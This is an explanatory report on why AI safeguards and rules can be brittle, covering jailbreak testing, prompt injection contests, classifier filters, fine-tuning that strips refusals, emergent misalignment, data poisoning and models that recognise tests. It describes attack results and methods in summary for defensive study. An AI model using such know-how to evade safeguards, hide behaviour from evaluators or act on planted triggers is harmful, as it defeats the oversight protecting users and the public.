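# Brittle safeguards and rules for advanced AI: the claim, the evidence and the case for layered defence

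## What it means to call a safeguard or a rule brittle

Companies that build general-purpose AI (chatbots, coding agents and other systems that can do many kinds of task) use technical safeguards against harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor models in use. Rules, which companies write for themselves or legislatures pass, set out when a safeguard must be in place. Many arguments about advanced AI start from the premise that both safeguards and rules are brittle, meaning that they work under the conditions their makers had in mind but fail when conditions change.

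People who agree that protections break easily draw opposite conclusions from it, which is the main reason to define the claim precisely. They might conclude that companies should stop building more capable systems until better protections exist, or that companies should combine many imperfect ones. They might also conclude that governments should spend on recovering from whatever harm gets through, or that legislators should hold off, since a rule that breaks in two years may reassure people more than it protects them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma that is compatible with all these conclusions: acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The report recommends no particular policy.

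### The layers and the rules around them

Their report is the second in a series that began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim paper in the same series, shows four layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. If a threat slips through a hole in one slice, the next may still stop it. This is called layered defence, or defence in depth, and it means arranging several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail.

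Training is the earliest layer of defence. Developers can remove harmful material from the data before a model learns from it. They can have people rate the model's answers and train it towards the ones the raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They can also devise attacks and train the model to withstand them (adversarial training). All three methods have well-known limits. The datasets are too big to clean with any certainty, and a model that has learned to please its raters will sometimes flatter its users. Adversarial training has the limit most relevant to brittleness. As Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so the model may remain vulnerable to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

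Deployment safeguards operate while the model is in use. Classifiers, programs that recognise harmful content, screen requests and answers. Monitors can read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. An operator can also put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits its effects on the outside world, or require a person to approve its actions. But classifiers use extra computing power and miss some attacks, a sandboxed agent cannot do jobs that require acting in the outside world, and people who approve a machine's decisions tend to trust it too much.

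Bengio and colleagues call the next layer post-deployment monitoring. It consists of tools that trace models and their products once they are out in the world, such as watermarks in images or identifying patterns in a model's parameters. The name is a little misleading, because watching live conversations belongs to deployment. Fairly simple editing can remove or forge a watermark.

Societal resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm after other protections have failed. The 2025 paper only mentions it, but the 2026 edition gives examples, such as screening systems that flag dangerous DNA sequences before anyone can order them, and offline backups that let an organisation rebuild its computers after an attack. There is little evidence that such measures work against AI-related harm.

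The 2025 drawing reasonably leaves out company policies and laws, because they don't block harmful answers themselves. They oblige, or at least commit, someone to install the filters that do. The 2026 edition defines layers more loosely and includes organisational measures. By the end of 2025, at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safety measures to the capabilities a company's models reach. Most of these frameworks use if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

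Laws have begun to require parts of this practice. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence published before December 2025, thought it was too early to tell what the new laws would change. Rules and safeguards do different work, so either can fail while the other holds.

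The caption of the 2025 drawing says that current techniques "are all flawed" but that layering them "can offer much stronger protection against risks". The 2026 edition softens the first part to "have flaws" and keeps the second. Its conclusion calls the techniques "improving but insufficient", although the report's contributors disagree about how far current safeguards will prove adequate. These statements are good evidence that no technique on the list is perfect, but weaker evidence that the techniques are brittle, because "flawed" could describe a filter that misses every third harmful request as well as one that misses nothing until somebody finds a way around it. Layering gives the stronger protection only if the layers fail independently of one another, and even then Bengio and colleagues expect it to do less about systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, than about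 accidents and misuse.

### What makes a failure brittle

The word comes from the study of materials. A brittle material breaks after absorbing very little energy, while a ductile one bends and stretches first. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis*, a 1999 paper from General Electric's research laboratory, carried the idea over to engineered systems. They compared two performance curves. One system does very well inside its specified limits and then plunges. The other never does as well, but declines gently once conditions pass the limit. Performance within tolerance they call hardness (H), performance outside it ductility (D), both as areas under the curve, and they define:

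brittleness = H / D

So a brittle system can work very well on most days. Bush and colleagues judge overall performance by weighting each side of the limit by its probability and by how much performance there matters to the user. Take two filters with invented numbers, using a single rate on each side of the limit in place of an area. Filter A stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests of the kinds its makers tested, and 5 of every 100 of other kinds. Filter B stops 80 and 60. A's brittleness is about 20 and B's about 1.3. If one harmful request in a hundred is of an unfamiliar kind, A stops 98% of the total and B 80%, so A is the better choice. B stops more once about 26% are unfamiliar. But if the unfamiliar requests come from skilled people, each of whom would do ten times the damage, B becomes the better choice at about 3%.

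In a communications network, the source of the General Electric engineers' examples, the chance of leaving the tolerance range depends mostly on the traffic. Attackers raise that chance for a filter because they choose the conditions and will look for the ones in which it does badly.

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines brittleness, in a sense closer to ordinary use, as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how hospitals, space agencies and other complex organisations cope with surprise, adds that every system has boundaries because its resources are finite. The problem is therefore what happens at the limit, and people's confidence about where it is, rather than the limit itself. He thinks systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible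 for them realise. In a later lecture, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods recalled that he had been pointing to this problem in autonomous systems since 1987, and that others had played it down by saying the next advance in AI would end it.

An AI safeguard or rule is brittle when it works under the conditions its makers built or tested it for, but fails sharply when those conditions change in a foreseeable way. If the change didn't have to be foreseeable, every measure would count as brittle, since something unforeseen can defeat any of them. A measure can also be brittle against one kind of change and not another. For example, a model's refusals may withstand any amount of pleading from ordinary users but disappear when someone retrains the model.

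People also use "brittle" loosely for four other faults. A weak measure often fails in the conditions it was meant for. For example, programs that try to recognise AI-generated content without a watermark have only limited success, even when nobody attacks them. An incomplete measure leaves some systems, actors or harms uncovered, however well it works where it applies. Most company frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, so even perfect compliance would do little about non-consensual intimate imagery. An absent measure is one that nobody applied. A measure is outdated when AI capabilities have overtaken it, as when so many models score near the top of a benchmark (a standard test) that it no longer distinguishes between them.

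The labels matter because each fault needs a different repair. A weak detector needs better engineering, but that would not help a framework that covers too few harms. An absent filter needs somebody to switch it on. Outdated measures need revision, and somebody responsible for noticing when they are out of date. Brittle safeguards do well in ordinary tests, so finding the fault means testing them under conditions their makers did not choose. Using one adjective for the whole field would also hide large differences in strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the cost of reliably defeating the safeguards of four leading models and found that the highest was more than a hundred times the lowest.

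Woods would draw one of these distinctions differently. He counts getting stuck in outdated approaches as one of three ways systems become brittle, along with exhausting their capacity to respond and having groups work at cross-purposes. This seems right as an account of causes. But a benchmark that gradually loses its meaning has not collapsed, and replacing it is routine work.

### Three cases

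A filter might stop almost all ordinary users but give way to an expert after ten hours. Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose guardrails were neutralised in about six hours by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. Such a filter is not weak, and it is not incomplete or absent either, since it covered the requests and was running. Whether it is brittle depends on what the expert has at the end of the ten hours. The filter is brittle if the expert has a universal jailbreak, an input that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, because protection then drops from nearly complete to nearly nil in one step, for the expert and for anyone the expert shares it with. If each new request takes another ten hours, the filter is not brittle, because misuse still takes a lot of work, as it should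 with a good lock.

Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This suggests that the safeguards are brittle, although Computer Weekly reported that the time testers needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. How well a safeguard holds also depends a good deal on monitoring. If an attacker needs ten hours to find a jailbreak, a company that monitors failed attempts can close the account in the third hour.

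Suppose a company switches off a good safeguard for an internal test. This can be reasonable, because testers may need to remove a model's usual restraints to find out the most it can do. If the model then causes harm that the safeguard would have prevented, the problem was that the safeguard was absent, not that it was brittle. A sturdier version would have changed nothing, and the fault lies with whoever decided what should protect outsiders during the test. The arrangement as a whole may well be brittle, however, if the company tests often with a single sandbox between the model and everyone else. It then depends on nobody ever getting a setting wrong.

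A law can be harder to classify. Suppose a law applies to every model whose initial training took more than a fixed amount of computing power, and new models reach the same abilities with less. This is plausible because Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing at the time of use. The law still binds every model above the threshold, but it is outdated because progress has made the threshold too high, and it is now incomplete because capable models fall below it. It is also brittle if the duties end abruptly at the threshold and the drafters could have foreseen the shift. The damage depends largely on how hard the threshold is to change. If a regulator can revise it in a month, the damage is small. But if a developer trims a training run to stay just under the threshold, a new threshold will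 create the same incentive.

### The changes of condition

Most claims of brittleness in AI concern one of four changes. The most familiar is the arrival of a determined attacker, who keeps trying new approaches where an ordinary user might rephrase a request and then give up. Bengio and colleagues estimate that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time within ten attempts.

Someone who can change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, doesn't have to outwit its safeguards. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, and changing them can undo safeguards that the developer added through training. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have reversed "unlearning", a technique for suppressing harmful knowledge in a model, by retraining on fewer than 100 examples. The download also doesn't include filters that run on the company's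 own servers, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A thief who stole the weights of a closed model would be in much the same position.

Tests and monitors can become less reliable as models become more capable. A test that measured a weaker model well may measure a stronger one badly, especially if the stronger model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the two. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and Bengio and colleagues found it more common in 2025 than before. Autonomous agents can also act faster than a human overseer can follow. In these cases, it is hardest to tell whether a safeguard is brittle or outdated. A test is outdated if it lost its value gradually, and brittle if it gave reassuring results until it failed.

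Safeguards can also be brittle because the people responsible for them give way to commercial or political pressure. Most of the promises in companies' frameworks are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own when keeping them becomes expensive. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Legislators can soften or postpone a law when a rival country seems to be pulling ahead. Woods gives the example of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, where an organisation under pressure to keep up production discounted evidence that the system was operating well outside its boundaries. This kind of brittleness is harder to measure than a filter's, which testers can attack a thousand times and count the failures, because a company drops a promise only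 once and outsiders mostly have to guess why.

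## Protections of closed models against deliberate misuse

People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, such as a chat page or a paid connection for programmers. Every request and answer passes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can check both, change the checks quickly and ban customers who attack them. Testers have spent thousands of hours attacking these protections and have published numerical results, so there is more evidence about them than about most safeguards. Some people conclude from the results that a determined attacker will always get through, and others that getting through is now hard enough to deter most attackers.

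### How refusal training and filters work together

In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it usually does so. But the same model has to interpret, judge and answer each request, so wording that makes it misread a request can also make it misjudge whether the request is harmful. Several developers have therefore put separate classifiers around their models.

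*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built such filters. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to generate many requests and answers. The researchers varied these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, then trained two classifiers on the result. One checks the request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every word or part of a word how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The developer can cover a new danger by adding it to the list and retraining the classifiers.

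A harmful exchange has to get past the input classifier, the model's tendency to refuse, and the output classifier. Each defence can block some attacks that another would miss. For example, the input classifier also blocks requests for disguised answers, which the output classifier might not recognise. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their attack tests, about 14% succeeded against refusal training alone and 0.5% against all three defences together.

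Developers often publish results for the model without its filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in April, reports tests on difficult conversations like those its users have. The model avoided prohibited output 97.9% of the time in conversations about violent wrongdoing and 99.3% of the time in those about non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI expects the live product to do better because it has other safeguards. These scores are good, but they mostly describe how the model behaves with ordinary users.

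### Expert hours as a measure

AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. AISI measures a safeguard by how long an expert has to work to defeat it. Its most quoted comparison, from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, found a 40-fold rise in this effort between two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, a tester looked for one universal jailbreak that would get it to comply, at a high rate, with requests for help with biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the first system, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and more than seven hours on the second, where the tester needed a jailbreak that nobody had used before.

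The rise is large, but it rests on two systems, which AISI does not name. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the change as happening "between model generations" and referred to "huge strides", which makes it sound like a trend across the industry. AISI was more careful, and noted that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of request one measures. It also warned that a model's compliance may not be a good guide to risk. The jailbreaks produced answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, but that doesn't show whether a novice could use those answers.

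Developers guard against biological misuse more heavily than against most other kinds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Xander Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. One reason is that developers build some monitors for a single category of request and rely on refusal training for the rest. Another is that biological weapons have few innocent uses, so a developer can block questions about them without annoying many customers. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Much of the protection outside biology is incomplete or weak rather than brittle.

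AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (an R² of 0.097), and the institute concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work the developer has put into it. This is encouraging because a company can decide to do the work, but nobody should expect better safeguards just because the next model is more capable.

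AISI's later results do not show that the hours needed for a jailbreak kept rising. In spring 2026 it jailbroke GPT-5.5 in about six hours. That jailbreak concerned cyberattacks rather than biology, so it doesn't show a decline either, and it may even suggest that strong protection has spread to a second subject. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini.

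Expert hours may soon be a less useful measure because experts are automating the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique took people time to invent, but using it to produce a second jailbreak may require little more than computer time.

### Prompt injection and the ten-try figure

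The tests described so far involve a user who wants something forbidden. AI agents, which can read mail, browse the web and operate other software for somebody, give attackers another opportunity. In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text meant to make the model ignore its instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the text is in a web page or document that the agent processes while working for someone else, who is then the victim.

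The largest public test of such attacks took place in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, AISI and elsewhere, reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. The agents worked with simulated tools in 44 invented settings, and an attack succeeded if the agent broke a stated rule, for example by disclosing private records or making a forbidden purchase. Over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke its rules many times. Measured by session, 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect attacks succeeded.

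Some of those successful attacks might not have worked in practice, because a user who was watching would have noticed them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes a later competition, points out that earlier benchmarks did not require attackers to hide what they had done.

The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* presents two findings side by side that are easy to confuse. One is the number of successful attacks in this competition. The other is that attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. Bengio and colleagues based the second on rates that AI developers had reported for major models shortly after release. That rate describes attacks, so it doesn't mean that half of all attackers get through. The rate had been falling slightly with newer models.

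A chance of one half over ten tries sounds alarming, and the chance per try behind it may be quite small. If every try has the same chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent of one another, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067

A safeguard that stops more than 93% of individual attempts still lets through half of the attackers who try ten times. After a hundred tries, 99.9% would have succeeded. If the safeguard stopped 99% of attempts, only about 10% of attackers would succeed within ten tries, but 63% would still succeed within a hundred. Limiting the number of tries can help as much as improving the safeguard. If the developer closed an account after three failures, an attacker's chance of getting past the first safeguard would fall from 50% to 19%, provided the attacker couldn't open another account.

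Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Targets also differ. Suppose the first attempt always succeeds against half of the targets, and no attempt ever succeeds against the other half. The success rate within ten attempts is again 50%, but further attempts don't raise it, and closing accounts after three failures achieves nothing. The ten-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to distinguish these situations.

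The competition's organisers ran 4,700 of the most effective attacks against 19 models. With a single query, the attacks broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, depending on the model. With ten queries, they broke nearly all of the rules for most models. Independent tries would give roughly that result, since a 20% chance of success per try grows to 89% over ten. The figure is much worse than one in two because these attacks were chosen for their effectiveness, and perhaps also because the developers' rates include later models such as GPT-5.

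The 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports OpenAI's tests with known prompt injections placed in the output of connected tools. These tests help show whether old weaknesses have returned, but they do not update the ten-try figure. A developer can train against known attacks, and the ten-try figure matters because attackers keep producing new ones.

### Two generations of Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how its filters perform under attack. The numbers come from several systems, and summaries often mix them up.

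The first was a prototype designed to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, and the company estimated that they spent 4,720 hours on it, or more than 3,000 by its cautious estimate. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The most successful person got six answered in equal detail, across all their reports.

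Testers did get some harmful answers, to the most resistant question in four reports and to the least resistant in more than 30, so the failure was closer to partial than total. Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful reports mostly exploited the way answers were graded rather than defeating the filters. A good filter can still fail if it is badly installed. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming error that let a little text through after the output classifier had already flagged it.

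However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it could not have been sold. Anthropic retrained its classifiers for chemical weapons and made them refuse less often. In a test of this version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, describes a public demonstration that followed. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past the classifiers on eight questions. The filters held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one.

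Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. They first attacked the previous generation again and found that judging requests and answers separately had left a gap. They replaced the input classifier with one that checks each answer together with the request that produced it. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a lighter check that runs first. In the final system, this check is a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier.

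| System | High-risk attacks found | Testers' queries | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | none in the bounty programme, some by outside experts | 27.8 | 0.036% |
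| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | none | 3.5 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as high-risk here if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions. The often-quoted 40-fold reduction in computing compares the final system with the compute-heavy one in the second row. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

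The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. Testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries. But they had found only four in 695,000 queries against the previous generation. At that rate, the expected number in 198,000 queries would be about 1.1, and testers would find none roughly one time in three. The drop in high-risk attacks is slightly stronger evidence. Testers found one, where the old rate would have produced 3.7, and chance alone would give a result that low about one time in nine. These estimates assume that discoveries are independent and that the tests were equally hard. Neither is quite true, because the questions and payments changed over the course of testing.

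The third row of the table is also a reason to be cautious about the fourth, because whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak depends heavily on who looks. Paid participants found none in the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### What stronger filters cost honest users

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also causes more refusals of innocent requests, which developers call over-refusal. The prototype's refusal rate reached 44%. Much of the engineering between the two generations aimed to escape this trade-off. The first stage now sends doubtful exchanges to a better classifier instead of refusing them, so it can use a lower threshold.

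Anthropic's reported 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, needs careful interpretation. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, which the company itself found statistically insignificant. The like-for-like comparison by Cunningham and colleagues shows a fall of about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Their two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

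One refusal in 2,000 requests is a small burden on average, but it falls unevenly. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The chemists and biologists with the best reasons to ask are therefore the most likely to be refused. Nearly everyone the filter stops may also be innocent. If one request in 100,000 were a real attempt at misuse (an invented figure), a million requests would contain ten such attempts, and the filter would refuse about 500 requests. A developer that also wants to ban people therefore can't ban everyone the filter stops, and has to look for repeated alarms or have somebody investigate.

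### Which attackers the protections stop

"Costly enough to deter" describes one case fairly well: a person without special training who wants detailed help with a biological or chemical weapon from a well-defended model. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its expert needed. The novice must also get many answers, all of them right. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of many steps, giving the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful tester achieved. If the steps were independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row would be 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, not an estimate. That is appropriate because a universal jailbreak can bypass the safeguards at every step, so the steps are not independent.

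However, the novice does not have to find that jailbreak personally. AISI's ten-minute result came from a weakness that was already public. Deterrence therefore depends on how quickly a developer notices a new jailbreak and repairs the filter, and the tests provide little evidence about this. During its public demonstration, Anthropic did not update the classifiers or investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. It also gave participants instant grades on their answers, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions, so real attacks on the same system should take longer. However, Anthropic paid the testers of its prototype as soon as they obtained answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give, and someone with a stronger motive would have kept going.

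"Always breakable" is the better description for patient attackers with money. The New York Times reported that AISI staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year. At that salary, assuming 1,800 working hours a year, seven hours of expert time cost less than £600. Even the hundred hours that testers needed for the universal jailbreak in the second row of the table cost about £8,000. Finding a skilled person and avoiding detection would add to this, but a government or a well-organised criminal group could easily afford it.

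The same reading applies to attackers who need to succeed only once, whatever their resources. Someone who plants an indirect prompt injection can target thousands of agents at almost no cost, so a success rate of a few per cent is enough. The attacker may also have no account for the developer to close. The reading also applies to subjects that developers protect only with refusal training, where an expert can find a jailbreak in ten minutes and others can copy it.

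AISI gives a different reason for strong filters, which applies even if they eventually fail. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so dangerous abilities will sooner or later appear in models that nobody has protected well. Good safeguards on the leading systems delay the point at which such an ability becomes cheap and easy to misuse. AISI calls this interval an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can use the same ability themselves and governments can prepare. The interval may be short, since AISI cites estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to eight months.

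## Safeguards on models whose weights can be changed

AISI's adaptation buffer ends when an ability reaches a model that anyone can download. The developer's filters stay on its servers, so the only protection left is what training put into the weights, and more training can remove it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, usually to make it better at a particular job. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models and can inspect a customer's examples and test the result, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do either when someone else fine-tunes it.

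### Why refusals disappear so quickly

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parameters behind refusals in the chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. After they excluded parameters that the model also needed for ordinary tasks, about 3% of the total remained. Removing these raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered without refusing from zero to over 90%, while its average accuracy on ordinary tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%. The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of those answers may have been useless.

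Locking these few parameters did little to preserve refusals when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless general instructions. After only 50 examples, 91% of harmful requests succeeded, both with no weights locked and with nearly half of them locked. With two-thirds locked, 85% still succeeded. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism. The experiment also shows that a business could remove a model's refusals by accident while adapting it to its own work.

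*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, which is that safety training mostly changes the opening words of a model's answers. Llama 2's chat version began 96% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers made each answer open with an apology and the start of a refusal. Safety training can therefore do very well in tests by changing little more than the opening words. Training examples don't normally include refusals that start by complying, and a model that always refuses at once never gets a penalty for what it might have written later. When the researchers fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the opening words changed most, and the rate of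 harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights.

Later work has made refusals less dependent on the first words of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin badly and then recover, which made it more robust to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one, well past the opening words. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs that an answer is harmful become clearer as the answer goes on, and the model could use these signs to refuse partway through.

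These results are encouraging for defence against attacks that change how an answer begins. They are less relevant to open weights, because someone who retrains a model can train away deep refusals as well as shallow ones. Qi and colleagues also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the opening words of an answer can change. A company could impose it on customers who fine-tune through its service, but not on people who have downloaded the model.

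### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can do more than remove refusals. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

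The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported that the fine-tuned model gave such answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Training on only 500 different examples had little effect. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) notes that neither dataset caused the effect. The flaws in the code therefore can't explain it alone, and it seems to matter what the examples imply about the character of whoever is answering.

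Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Models that had never learned to refuse were affected about as much as the others, so emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they named the "toxic persona", that grew stronger after training on the wrong advice. Amplifying it in the ordinary model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them less malicious.

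On this account, a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and later training on narrow bad examples pushes it towards a villainous one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of similar patterns in four open-weight models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant structure before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes that structure a more plausible cause of the misalignment.

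Other researchers think the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that existing explanations rely too heavily on subjective readings of models' internal activity. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. A standard test still classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, both above the 4.0% another group had reported after training on insecure code.

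Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. The two newest models shifted least, but the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, so this may not mean that newer models are sturdier. Ministral also became less capable, which may have inflated its score.

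Fine-tuning on the same questions with good answers caused almost no shift, so the questions alone do not explain the effect. But averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions used in most earlier studies, although the models showed more discrimination on other tests. The 20% rate for GPT-4o is therefore a poor predictor of how another model will respond. The damage may also be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely with only about 200 harmless examples. That helps a developer who notices the problem, but not one who tests a model only on the narrow job it was adapted for.

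### Poisoned training data

An attacker can influence a model's weights without access to them by planting documents where a developer will collect training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of documents needed to poison them hardly varied. Bengio and colleagues put the number at as few as 250. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues' largest dataset was 43 times the size of their smallest, so under that assumption an attacker would have needed 43 times as many documents.

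The planted behaviour appears only in response to specific prompts, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned data for fine-tuning. The leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so it is an extrapolation to say that 250 documents would be enough to poison them. Poisoning threatens both closed and open models, but the developer of a closed model may still catch the bad output with a classifier and can replace the model once somebody finds the fault.

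### Filtering dangerous material before training

Fine-tuning can easily revive knowledge that a model has merely learned to withhold. If the model never had the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it. To test how much difference this makes, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the available text and others on text without documents about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). The stricter of two filters removed about 8% of the documents from the main training data. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

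The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biological text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid a rival safeguard, but it did not restore any of the biology missing from the filtered models.

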